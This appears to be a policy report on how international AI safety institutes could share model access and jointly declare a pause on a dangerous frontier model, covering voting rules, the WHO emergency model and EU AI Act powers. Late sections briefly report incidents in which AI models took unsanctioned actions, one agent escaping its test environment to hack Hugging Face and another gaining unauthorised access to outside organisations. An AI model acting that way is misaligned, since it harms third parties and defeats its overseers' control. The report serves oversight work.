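On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organisations. The Financial Times revealed on 9 September that the company had not given the model to the British institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had announced it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

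The British government's public response was mild, with the Cabinet Office saying that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Others were more worried. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) reported fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) described a fear in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future. Allies would find that harder to accept because the US administration has not disclosed the security framework it uses.

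On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the American government had tested them. According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

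An American official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also said the developers were "American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The security argument has some force, since a model that finds flaws in software is a danger to anyone who hasn't fixed them. But it only justifies a delay, whereas the argument from nationality would apply indefinitely, because the companies will still be American after the flaws are fixed.

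The claim about every new model is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and the British institute tested it that same week, although OpenAI rated its hacking ability as "critical". The American agencies may already have finished their review, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with their own government, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented.

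Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports, but the practical gap was probably longer. If the institute could get Mythos 5.1 only after the reversal, it waited at least 40 days from that model's launch. If the companies had already withheld the models they launched on 22 September, the reversal came 19 days after that launch, too late for any pre-release test. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) called the episode a second blow to the institute within a month.

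The September request seems to have had no legal force, but Anthropic appears to have complied. American developers need their government's goodwill, especially after the export controls in June, so an informal request may be enough. The reversal allowed them to share models with Britain but did not require it, and the reports do not mention the network's other members. Washington could make the same request again just when a joint finding is needed.

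### Whether a pause trigger would end access

Developers now share unreleased models with the institutes partly because doing so has few drawbacks for them. They can fix the flaws that the institutes find, and they can tell customers and governments that outsiders have checked their work. If a bad result could trigger a pause, sharing would become much riskier, and developers might stop doing it.

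A rough calculation shows when this would happen. Let B be what a test is worth to the developer, C what a pause would cost it, and p the chance of a pause if it shares the model. It might still face a pause without sharing, for example because a rival's model proves dangerous. Let q be that chance. The developer gains from sharing only if

B > (p − q) × C.

Suppose a test is worth $50 million to a developer and a pause would cost it $5 billion. The developer will share its model only if doing so raises the chance of a pause by less than one percentage point. Developers have little to fear from sharing a harmless model but good reason to withhold one they suspect is dangerous, so the institutes could lose access to the models they most need to test.

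A joint trigger would ease this problem in two ways. A pause that also stops rivals hurts each developer less, which lowers C. And if a test of a rival's model can start the pause, a developer gains less by hiding its own. The institutes could also treat a refusal as grounds for suspicion, which would raise q, but to do so fairly they would need to know why the developer had refused. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, outsiders could not tell for two weeks whether the company or the White House was responsible, and the company's part in the decision is still unclear.

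The American policy is a likelier explanation than retaliation for Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, because Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations. The timing does look bad, since the launch came four weeks after the institute published an embarrassing finding about Mythos 5 on 4 August 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company did not explain its decision or link it to the finding. OpenAI's behaviour also counts against retaliation. The institute catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in July, 2 of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI still let it test Astra about a month later. In October, Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations of the incident on the same day.

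So cooperation continued after one bad result. But that result brought the developers only some bad publicity, which is minor compared with a halt to their main business. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if the next finding could shut down a training run.

The obvious response is to require access by law. A developer could then no longer protect itself by refusing, and openness would not put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. Some developers might welcome this. In June, Anthropic called for government testing rules to be put into "strong regulation" and applied equally to all frontier developers.

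A duty to submit models for testing would work reliably only if the developer's home government imposed it, or at least did not obstruct it. Suppose Britain required developers to submit every frontier model before selling it there, and the United States then banned the export of one of those models. The developer could obey both governments only by staying out of the British market, so British customers would lose the model and British testers still would not see it. A larger market such as the EU has more leverage, but it would face the same conflict.

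If an American law gave CAISI access to every frontier model, CAISI could measure the danger, but the other nine members would learn of it only if the US government chose to tell them. For a joint finding, the law would also have to let foreign institutes test the models or require CAISI to share its results, and the October reversal falls far short of either.

A law also can't easily secure everything developers now provide willingly. It could require them to hand over a model with its filters off for a fixed number of weeks, but it would be harder to make their engineers explain the model's quirks or point out where a test has gone wrong. An unwilling developer could withhold that help and still comply with the law, and testers may then underestimate what the model can do.

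Governments could also leave the model in the United States and have CAISI run tests that the other institutes had designed, then send them the complete records. That would partly address the American worry about security, and the other institutes could check the records for faults. They would still depend on CAISI to set the tests up properly. Given the gap between South Korea's and Singapore's scores, they would want a say in the set-up and would probably want their own staff present.

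## How the institutes could decide together

Even with access to the model and to each other's records, the institutes would need a way to turn several opinions into one decision. The network has published no procedure for this. Its members may have private understandings, but developers and governments can hardly promise to respect a procedure they have never seen.

### What the published texts leave out

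The network would need a voting procedure, a quorum (the minimum number of members for a valid decision), a danger threshold, a way to meet at short notice, and someone authorized to speak for it before it could declare a pause. Its public documents, starting with the Seoul Statement that the UK government published, provide none of these. According to NIST, members were due to discuss governance at the San Francisco launch, but there is no public record of what they decided.

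Members came closest to agreeing on a threshold in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The EU's AI Office coordinated this text with Britain, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). The members suggested comparing risks with thresholds, deciding in advance how much risk is tolerable, and describing example scenarios in which a model would reach the limit. One such scenario could be an AI that can break into power grids. But the members wrote no scenarios and set no limits, and they agreed that each would "retain flexibility" over its trade-offs between risk and benefit. Two institutes could therefore accept the same measurement and draw opposite conclusions while both following the statement.

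The statement also asks assessors to consider the views of companies, civil society and academics, including when they interpret results. That is sensible for routine work, but in an emergency it would give the developer a chance to argue for delay.

No published rule lets a worried member call an emergency meeting. The members have mostly met alongside research conferences and AI summits, on average about every four months, so there is only about a one-in-three chance that a scheduled meeting would fall in the six weeks before the release in the hypothetical case. A video call would solve this problem if the members agreed to hold one.

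They also have no common voice, because each member publishes through its own government. When the network released its list of evaluation practices in February 2026, UK AISI presented the items as areas of consensus, while NIST called the consensus "preliminary" and added that it reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Such differences hardly matter for advice on methods, but if two governments described a pause declaration that differently, the developer could choose the version it preferred.

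The best description of how the network decides comes from an outside organization, CSIS, which wrote in 2024 that the network worked "by default" through consensus or by letting members opt in. Its later practice fits this, since three institutes ran the pilot test and nine ran the larger exercises. Opting in could also work for a warning. Six of the ten institutes could publish a joint finding without anyone's permission, and governments might take it seriously. But the finding would represent only those six, and the other four could publish a different one.

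### What the coordinator can do

Britain has been Network Coordinator since December 2025. The UK government described the job only as helping to shape work on measurement. UK AISI promised to lead the drafting of guidance, which the network published in July 2026. The institute also wrote of the role "in 2026", which suggests a fixed term, but neither it nor the government said when the role ends or how members choose the next coordinator.

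In practice, a coordinator can probably do more than this. It can propose a call, circulate evidence, draft a statement and ask the others to sign. That would be useful in an emergency, because somebody has to write the first draft. But as coordinator, Britain cannot make the others attend, and it cannot commit them to anything.

The role could also put Britain in an awkward position. Its institute is one of the two most likely to find a danger in an unreleased model, so it might have to lead the discussion of whether its own finding is right. It also depends on American developers for access to their models. A coordinator with no testing programme of its own would be freer to press the matter, though it would understand the evidence less well.

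### Proposals for organising the network

Several think tanks proposed firmer structures before the San Francisco launch. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, described the network at that time as a gathering of entities more than an entity itself. Their paper, for the think tank IAPS, proposed three kinds of membership:

- Core members: countries with established institutes, which would vote and lead working groups.
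- Associate members: countries whose work on AI safety was just beginning, which would join working groups and observe decisions.
- Observers: other countries, companies, universities and international organisations, which would contribute expertise to particular projects.

They also proposed a small secretariat, with permanent places for the most developed institutes (probably the British and American ones) and one to three rotating places for other core members. Some working groups would be permanent and others would last for a single project.

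But Adan and colleagues did not design any of this for deciding on a pause. They thought that the acceptable level of risk from AI is mainly a question of values, and that the network should leave that question to others. If so, governments could agree in advance which abilities are intolerable, and the institutes would decide only whether a model has them. The institutes are better qualified to answer that question, and a government would find it harder to dismiss their answer as foreign politics.

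CSIS warned that consensus can make it hard to act, and recommended giving members influence in proportion to the money, expertise and effort they contribute. At the time, the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff, and most annual budgets were around $10 million, compared with Britain's $65 million. Giving the larger institutes more weight makes some sense for judging evidence, because they can probably test more thoroughly. This weighting would also give the United States a large say in whether American companies must stop.

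The Future Society's *Safer together* (2024), a post on the OECD's AI policy site, compared three ways to host a secretariat for the network. Rotating it among members would share influence, but priorities might shift with each host. A permanent host country would offer continuity at the risk of seeming biased. An international organisation such as the OECD or the UN would bring legitimacy and legal protection, but its procedures could slow the response to a new danger. The post also suggested protocols for emergency communication, which a pause trigger would need wherever the secretariat was based.

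The members have adopted little of this, at least in public. They have announced no secretariat, voting tiers, weighted votes or emergency protocol, and they list all ten members as equals. The move from an American chair to a British coordinator looks like a modest form of rotation. Something like working groups exists, since the San Francisco meeting had separate tracks on AI-generated content, testing and risk assessment, and members have since led individual projects. The members have also roughly followed the CSIS suggestion to meet about every six months.

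The network has no common budget either. NIST reported that governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million at the launch, but the money was for research on AI-generated content, and the governments planned to spend their share mainly through their own programmes. A separate emergency fund for repeating an urgent test might matter more to a small institute than a vote would.

### Five rules and their errors

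An alarm rule can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Members of the network (NAAIMES) know this trade-off from ordinary testing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, their July 2026 guidance, mentions hiring software. One employer may care most about not overlooking strong candidates, and another about screening out weak ones.

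A simple model shows how much the choice of rule matters. Five institutes test a model, and each decides independently whether to raise an alarm. If the model is dangerous, each notices with probability 0.7. If it is harmless, each raises a false alarm with probability 0.05. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured them for real institutes. Let d be the chance that one institute raises an alarm, so d is 0.7 for a dangerous model and 0.05 for a harmless one. The chance of a declaration is then:

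- Any one institute: 1 − (1 − d)^5
- A majority, meaning at least three of the five: 10d^3(1 − d)^2 + 5d^4(1 − d) + d^5
- Unanimity: d^5
- A majority that includes the developer's home institute: d × [1 − (1 − d)^4 − 4d(1 − d)^3]

In the last formula, the d at the front is the chance that the home institute raises an alarm, and the bracket is the chance that at least two of the other four do.

| Rule | Real danger detected | False alarm about a harmless model |
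|---|---|---|
| Any one institute | 99.8% | 22.6% |
| Three of five | 83.7% | 0.12% |
| Three of five, including the home institute | 64.1% | 0.07% |
| All five | 16.8% | 0.00003% |

Unanimity is hard to defend on these figures because it misses five out of six dangerous models. The choice between the any-one rule and the majority rule is closer. If the institutes test 20 models a year and one of them is dangerous, the any-one rule produces about four false alarms a year, and fewer than one in five of its declarations is right. The majority rule produces a false alarm about once in 45 years, but misses the dangerous model about one time in six.

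Which rule is better depends on how bad it is to miss a danger compared with pausing unnecessarily. If one model in 20 is dangerous, the any-one rule does less expected harm when a missed danger is more than about 27 times as bad as an unnecessary pause. Someone who thinks a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe may well believe it is that bad. But the calculation assumes that governments and developers would respond to the tenth alarm as they did to the first, which seems unlikely if most of the earlier ones were false.

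Counting votes also gives positive and negative results equal weight, but one documented success should count for more than several failures when the institutes are judging a model's abilities. If one institute gets a model to break into a replica of a power grid and can show the others how, the model can do it, even if four institutes tried and failed. This argument is weaker for a model's tendencies, such as whether it would attack without being asked, because one strange run may be an accident or a fault in the test.

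The rules also differ in speed. Suppose the five institutes finish testing after one, two, three, five and nine weeks, and each finds the danger. The any-one rule gives a declaration after one week and the majority rule after three. Unanimity takes nine weeks, which is three weeks after the release in the hypothetical case. A rule that requires the home institute's agreement could take just as long if that institute is the slowest, which its government could ensure.

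Political pressure works differently under each rule. If any one institute can trigger a pause, a government could misuse its own institute to hold back a foreign competitor. Under a majority rule, it would need at least two partners. Under unanimity, a government could protect its developer by controlling a single vote, and so could an ally that wanted a favour. Requiring the home institute's agreement gives this power to block a pause specifically to the government that would lose the most from one.

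In this example, the home-institute rule lowers detection by about 20 percentage points even if the home institute is honest. If that institute never raises an alarm about its own country's developers, the rule detects nothing. An ordinary majority would still detect 65.2% of dangers, because three of the other four institutes could outvote the home institute. That is slightly more than the home-institute rule detects when the home institute is honest.

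Still, the veto has a practical justification. The home government has the most power to enforce a pause, and it may ignore a declaration that its own experts reject. A foreign majority might fail to persuade Washington without CAISI's support. Instead of a veto, the network could give the home institute a few days to publish its objections and then let the majority decide. The home government could still refuse to act, but it would have to explain its refusal publicly.

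### When the institutes share their mistakes

The benefits of a majority depend on the institutes making independent mistakes. If all five rely on the same test and the same data, they reach the same answer. Every rule in the table then performs no better than a single institute, detecting a real danger 70% of the time and raising a false alarm 5% of the time.

Partial dependence does a lot of damage too. If the institutes share one result half the time and work independently the other half, the majority rule detects 76.8% of dangers, and false alarms rise from 0.12% to about 2.6%:

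- Detection: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 83.7% = 76.8%
- False alarms: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.12% ≈ 2.6%

Real institutes would share many sources of error. NAAIMES advises evaluators to begin by surveying public benchmarks, and notes that software such as Inspect and Moonshot includes many of them. If a benchmark contains a mistake, or if a model was trained on its answers, several institutes could reproduce the same wrong score. *Safer together* proposed that members recognise each other's evaluations, so that a test in one country would count in all of them. This would save money in routine work, but in a decision about a pause, five institutes' votes could rest on a single test.

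The institutes learned to test in similar ways through the joint exercises, which makes their scores easier to compare but also makes shared mistakes more likely. They could agree on what to measure and how to grade it, but each write their own questions and build their own agents. They would have to find out why any results differed, as they did in the pilot, but matching results would be stronger evidence because a shared mistake would be a less likely explanation.

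Assuming five independent institutes is also optimistic, because few members can test unreleased models. With just the American and British institutes, letting either one raise the alarm would detect 91% of dangers, with a false alarm rate of 9.75%. If both must agree, the figures are 49% and 0.25%. Other members could vote after reading the American and British records, but their votes would not be based on independent tests. A quorum should therefore count only the institutes that examined the model, and the network would have to decide what kind of examination qualifies.

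### An expert panel

The remaining option is a separate panel of experts that reads all the results and gives a single judgement. It could recognise that one convincing demonstration outweighs four failed attempts, or that five alarms come from one faulty test. The worked example gives no fixed error rate for the panel, because the panel doesn't have to follow a formula. If it just followed the majority, it would make the same mistakes as the majority and take longer to make them.

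A panel shifts political pressure to the choice of its members. Governments might prefer experts who agree with them, and many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers or hope to. Fixed terms, public declarations of interests and a ban on judging a recent employer's model would help. The panel would also need to be appointed and given security clearances before an emergency, since choosing experts could easily take longer than the six weeks before a release.

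*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. In November, the signatories of the Paris declaration, which the Dutch government published, agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. Their agreement is a reason to decide jointly, but it doesn't settle who should have the final say.

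The institutes could also combine a panel and a vote in stages. Any one institute could demand new tests and an urgent meeting, and a panel or a majority could then decide on a pause. In the worked example, if every alarm leads to a new, independent round of tests, and a pause then requires alarms from three of the five institutes, they detect 83.5% of dangers, almost as many as with a single majority vote. About 77% of harmless models never need the second round. The gain depends on new tests, since a second look at the same data would repeat the same mistakes.

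### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO) has long had a procedure to raise an international alarm on uncertain evidence. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, a government must notify the WHO of any event that may become an international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO can also take reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers, and ask the government to verify them.

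The World Health Organization's Director-General convenes an emergency committee of outside experts for advice, but alone decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". In July 2022, more members of the committee on mpox opposed a declaration than supported one, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency anyway. This arrangement combines a panel's expertise with the speed of a single decision-maker, but it puts a lot of pressure on that person.

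The Director-General must consult the government of the country where the outbreak began, but that government cannot veto the decision. It can present its case to the committee and nominate an expert to serve on it. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General consults the committee and then decides. The network could treat a developer's home institute in much the same way.

A declaration has modest legal force. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which governments may ignore. These lapse after three months unless renewed. A government that imposes much stricter limits on travel or trade than the WHO recommends must report them and give its reasons. Stronger duties, such as reporting outbreaks, apply whether or not there is an emergency.

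The Ebola epidemic in West Africa shows how slow such a system can be. The WHO reported the outbreak in Guinea in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that it was out of control. Director-General Margaret Chan declared an emergency only on 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. Internal emails that the Associated Press later obtained showed that senior officials had worried about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies. The agency also had reason to fear false alarms, because critics had accused it of exaggerating the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

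An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, criticised the delay in 2015. It also found that nearly a quarter of the WHO's member states had gone beyond the agency's advice with travel bans and other measures. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, though an earlier declaration might not have prevented most of these deaths. The emails suggest that a formal right to decide does not protect an official from political pressure.

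The declaration came much faster with COVID-19. The WHO learned of the cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly, and Tedros waited. The committee met again on 30 January and supported a declaration, which Tedros made the same day. There were then fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China.

Most governments did little in response to the warning. An independent panel under Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that the declaration could have come a week earlier. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because so many countries waited to see what would happen. Some reacted strongly only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal effect under the regulations. The week's delay in declaring the emergency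 probably did less harm than the weeks of inaction that followed.

The committee had also complained in January that the rules had no level between an emergency and no emergency, and had asked for one. In 2024, the WHO's member states instead agreed on a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that spread widely, threaten to overwhelm health systems, cause serious social or economic disruption, and require a rapid, coordinated international response. The change came into force in September 2025, along with a stronger role for the WHO in helping countries get vaccines and medicines during an emergency. The WHO's recommendations remain non-binding. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, having already given notice that it would leave the WHO.

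A level below the pause declaration might be more useful to the network. The institutes could first issue an alert that obliges members to retest within days, and declare a pause only if the findings are confirmed. Members could agree to an alert more easily because a mistaken one would do little harm, and they would get some practice at deciding together before they had to decide on a pause.

The comparison has limits. The WHO has a binding agreement, a permanent staff and an elected head, while the network has statements of intent and a coordinator. Once a disease crosses borders, doctors in other countries can eventually study it without the first country's permission, but an unreleased model stays on its developer's computers, and other countries might never see it. An outbreak has also usually made people ill before anyone declares an emergency, whereas a pause declaration would ideally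 come before any harm, and so would rest on tests that the developer disputes.

When the WHO makes a declaration, it mostly asks governments to do more, such as looking for cases and treating patients, and it often advises them not to restrict trade or travel. The affected country may lose tourists and exports, but it also gets help with an outbreak it wants to end. With a pause declaration, the institutes would instead ask a government to stop some of its most valuable companies from doing work that the government may want them to continue.

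## What a declaration could compel developers abroad to do

If the institutes declared a pause and Washington did nothing, the other nine members of the network would have to influence American developers working in a country none of them governs. They have some power to do this, mainly because the developers want to sell to their citizens, but they could use it to restrict a model's release much more effectively than its training or internal use.

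### Where a government's orders stop

A government can write rules about what foreigners do abroad, and many do when the effects reach their own citizens, but enforcing those rules is harder. In a 1927 case about a collision between a French and a Turkish steamship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Country A can therefore question people on its own territory, fine a company that has money there, or ban a product from sale there, but it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Country B or have the electricity cut off.

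A rule can achieve little against a foreign company that has no assets the regulator can seize, as the case of Clearview AI shows. The American company built a face-recognition database from photos on the internet. France's privacy regulator fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied to the Dutch regulator that it had no place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

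Frontier developers are easier to reach because they have foreign offices and millions of foreign customers. A government can set conditions for selling in its market, including conditions on what a company does elsewhere. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, although both companies were American and the US authorities had approved the deal. The companies gave up the merger because they needed the European market. In principle, a government could likewise ban every product of a developer that kept training after a pause declaration, though a training run is much easier to hide than a merger.

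A foreign government has direct power over training only if part of the work happens on its territory. If a developer in Country B rents a data centre in Country A, Country A can order the data centre to shut down. Some countries also make components that data centres need, such as memory chips in South Korea, and could stop exporting them. This would delay the developer's next data centre, but it would not stop a training run on chips the developer already owns.

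### What the EU AI Office can order

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, is the only member of the network that itself enforces a law on advanced AI models. That law, the AI Act, sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter duties for providers of the most capable ones, because these may pose a "systemic risk" of large-scale harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, an annotated copy of the Act's rules on scope, the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

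These duties began in August 2025. But the Commission could investigate violations, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported. Its powers now fall into four groups:

- Information: the European Commission's *Article 91* lets it request a provider's documents and anything else it needs to check compliance.
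- Testing: under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model, use outside experts and request access, including to source code.
- Measures: the European Commission's *Article 93* lets it ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.
- Fines: the European Commission's *Article 101* allows up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

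Article 93 speaks of a "request", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine, so it works much like an order. The Commission must first let the provider respond to its preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. (Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a limit of 1% of turnover for refusing information or access, but the current text applies the 3% limit to those refusals too.)

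A fine may not be enough to make a developer pause. The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion. In the earlier example, a pause cost the developer $5 billion, so it would save money by paying the fine instead. The Commission could presumably fine it again, but each round would take time.

As worded, Article 93 could let the Commission act quickly. The Commission needs a completed evaluation before it can demand measures against a systemic risk, but it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model without one, as long as the request is "necessary and appropriate". A provider would probably challenge a recall made without an evaluation, so the Commission would need good evidence, which a joint finding by the institutes could supply.

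The Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before making a request. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. This might be the EU's best way to influence a training run in another country. The Commission could hardly order an American company to stop training a successor model, but it could hold the company to an offer to stop.

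### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act already has a procedure for warning about dangerous models. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. According to the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must include facts and reasons.

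Unlike the network, the panel has a published decision rule. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes if all 60 places are filled. The panel's founding regulation also provides for public declarations of interest, which would help with the conflicts of interest that any expert panel on AI is likely to have.

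An alert does not oblige the Commission to do anything. The operative text of the Act says only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, once it has informed a board of national representatives, although an introductory passage, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

The network has no formal part in this procedure, but it could supply the evidence. The experts may include information they gathered on their own initiative, such as a report from the British or Japanese institute. In the power-grid case, Country A's testers could send their records to the AI Office, a fellow member of the network, and the panel could vote on an alert within days if its experts were ready. This seems to be the shortest existing legal route from a foreign institute's finding to an enforceable order.

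The Commission has so far used its new powers cautiously. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the right to enforce them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

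By mid-October, ten weeks after the powers took effect, the Commission's only publicly known steps were requests for information. That is already longer than the six weeks before the release in the power-grid case, though the Commission might move faster in an emergency. It may also have too few staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put the new enforcement team at 38 people. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 by 2030.

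### Models that are not on the market

The EU's powers are weakest before a model is released, when a pause would be most useful. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market. It also excludes models that exist solely for scientific research. A developer could therefore argue that the AI Office has no authority over an unreleased model, even a dangerous one.

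The Commission disagrees, at least in part. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. The two positions can be reconciled if the duties apply to models that providers eventually sell in the EU. A provider would then have to show that it had also managed the risks earlier. But that reading offers no obvious way to stop the training of a model that never reaches the EU.

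A dispute over two incidents from the summer of 2026 may partly settle what the EU can compel developers abroad to do. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers objected that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers testing.

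The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the model attacked real companies. That argument seems weak, because the phrase suggests a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and these developers had meant to keep their models inside. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing. Gori says the difficulty arises because the AI Act regulates products, so most of its concepts assume that somebody is selling something.

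Internal use of models by developers is a separate problem. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but thinks it does unless the company developed and uses the model only for scientific research.

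One argument for this reading is that the Act covers AI systems a provider supplies "for own use in the Union". This would seem to include a model that a developer's programmers in Dublin use to write code, though the developer could avoid this by giving the model only to its staff in California. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if the output of their system is used inside it, which might include code that an internal model wrote for a product sold in Europe. The Act would then apply even if only staff in California used the model, but a court would have to interpret "output" very broadly.

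The European Commission's own guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives the argument some support. Under this guidance, a provider places a model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Purely internal processes are excepted, but not for models with systemic risk, which would include the model in the power-grid case.

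### What the other members can do

The British institute and CAISI test and advise, but neither can order a developer to do anything. The American government can order most frontier developers to act because they are based in the United States. It imposed the export controls of June 2026 under a law that Congress had written for other purposes.

On 4 December 2026, three major bills that would let the government block dangerous models were before Congress, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

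The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to providing the powers a pause would need. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or how much computing power and other inputs go into developing them. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the act, the network could address its declaration to an official able to stop the work directly.

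American states have acted sooner but less forcefully. The laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law does, however, require large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, as Pistillo notes. A state could learn of a danger this way and pass on the warning.

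The remaining seven members have a mixture of research bodies, light laws and plans:

| Member | Body | Law or policy on AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, inside a public technology agency | Under a 2025 law, the government can investigate harms and advise companies, but not fine them |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, inside a public research institute | Under a law in force since January 2026, a ministry can order violations to stop |
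| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, based at a university | Mostly voluntary frameworks and testing tools |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute, inside the industry department | A broad AI bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025 | The government chose in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws |
| France | INESIA, which coordinates existing public bodies | The EU AI Act applies, and the Commission enforces its rules on general-purpose models |
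| Kenya | The government takes part directly | A 2025 strategy sets out plans for regulation |

South Korea's law is the most relevant to a cross-border pause. It covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and requires large foreign companies to name a local representative. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to matter to a frontier developer. The developer might still care about its reputation and its access to Korean customers.

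### From a declaration to lost sales

Suppose in the third week of the power-grid case, the institutes declare that the developer should postpone the release, stop using the model internally and stop training its successor. Country B's government refuses to act. The other governments then have to turn the declaration into orders under their own laws, and some will take longer than others. The EU could start with an alert from its panel. Governments without an AI law could look for another legal basis or ask their parliaments for one, which might take months.

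Italy's privacy regulator has already got changes from a foreign AI developer without any law on AI. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data. But ChatGPT stayed available almost everywhere else, and the order did not interrupt OpenAI's research.

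In the power-grid case, the orders would cost the developer sales. How much depends on how many countries take part and on what they ban. If R is the developer's annual revenue, s the share of it from the participating countries, f the fraction of those sales that the orders block, and T the length of the ban in years, then the loss is

L = R × s × f × T.

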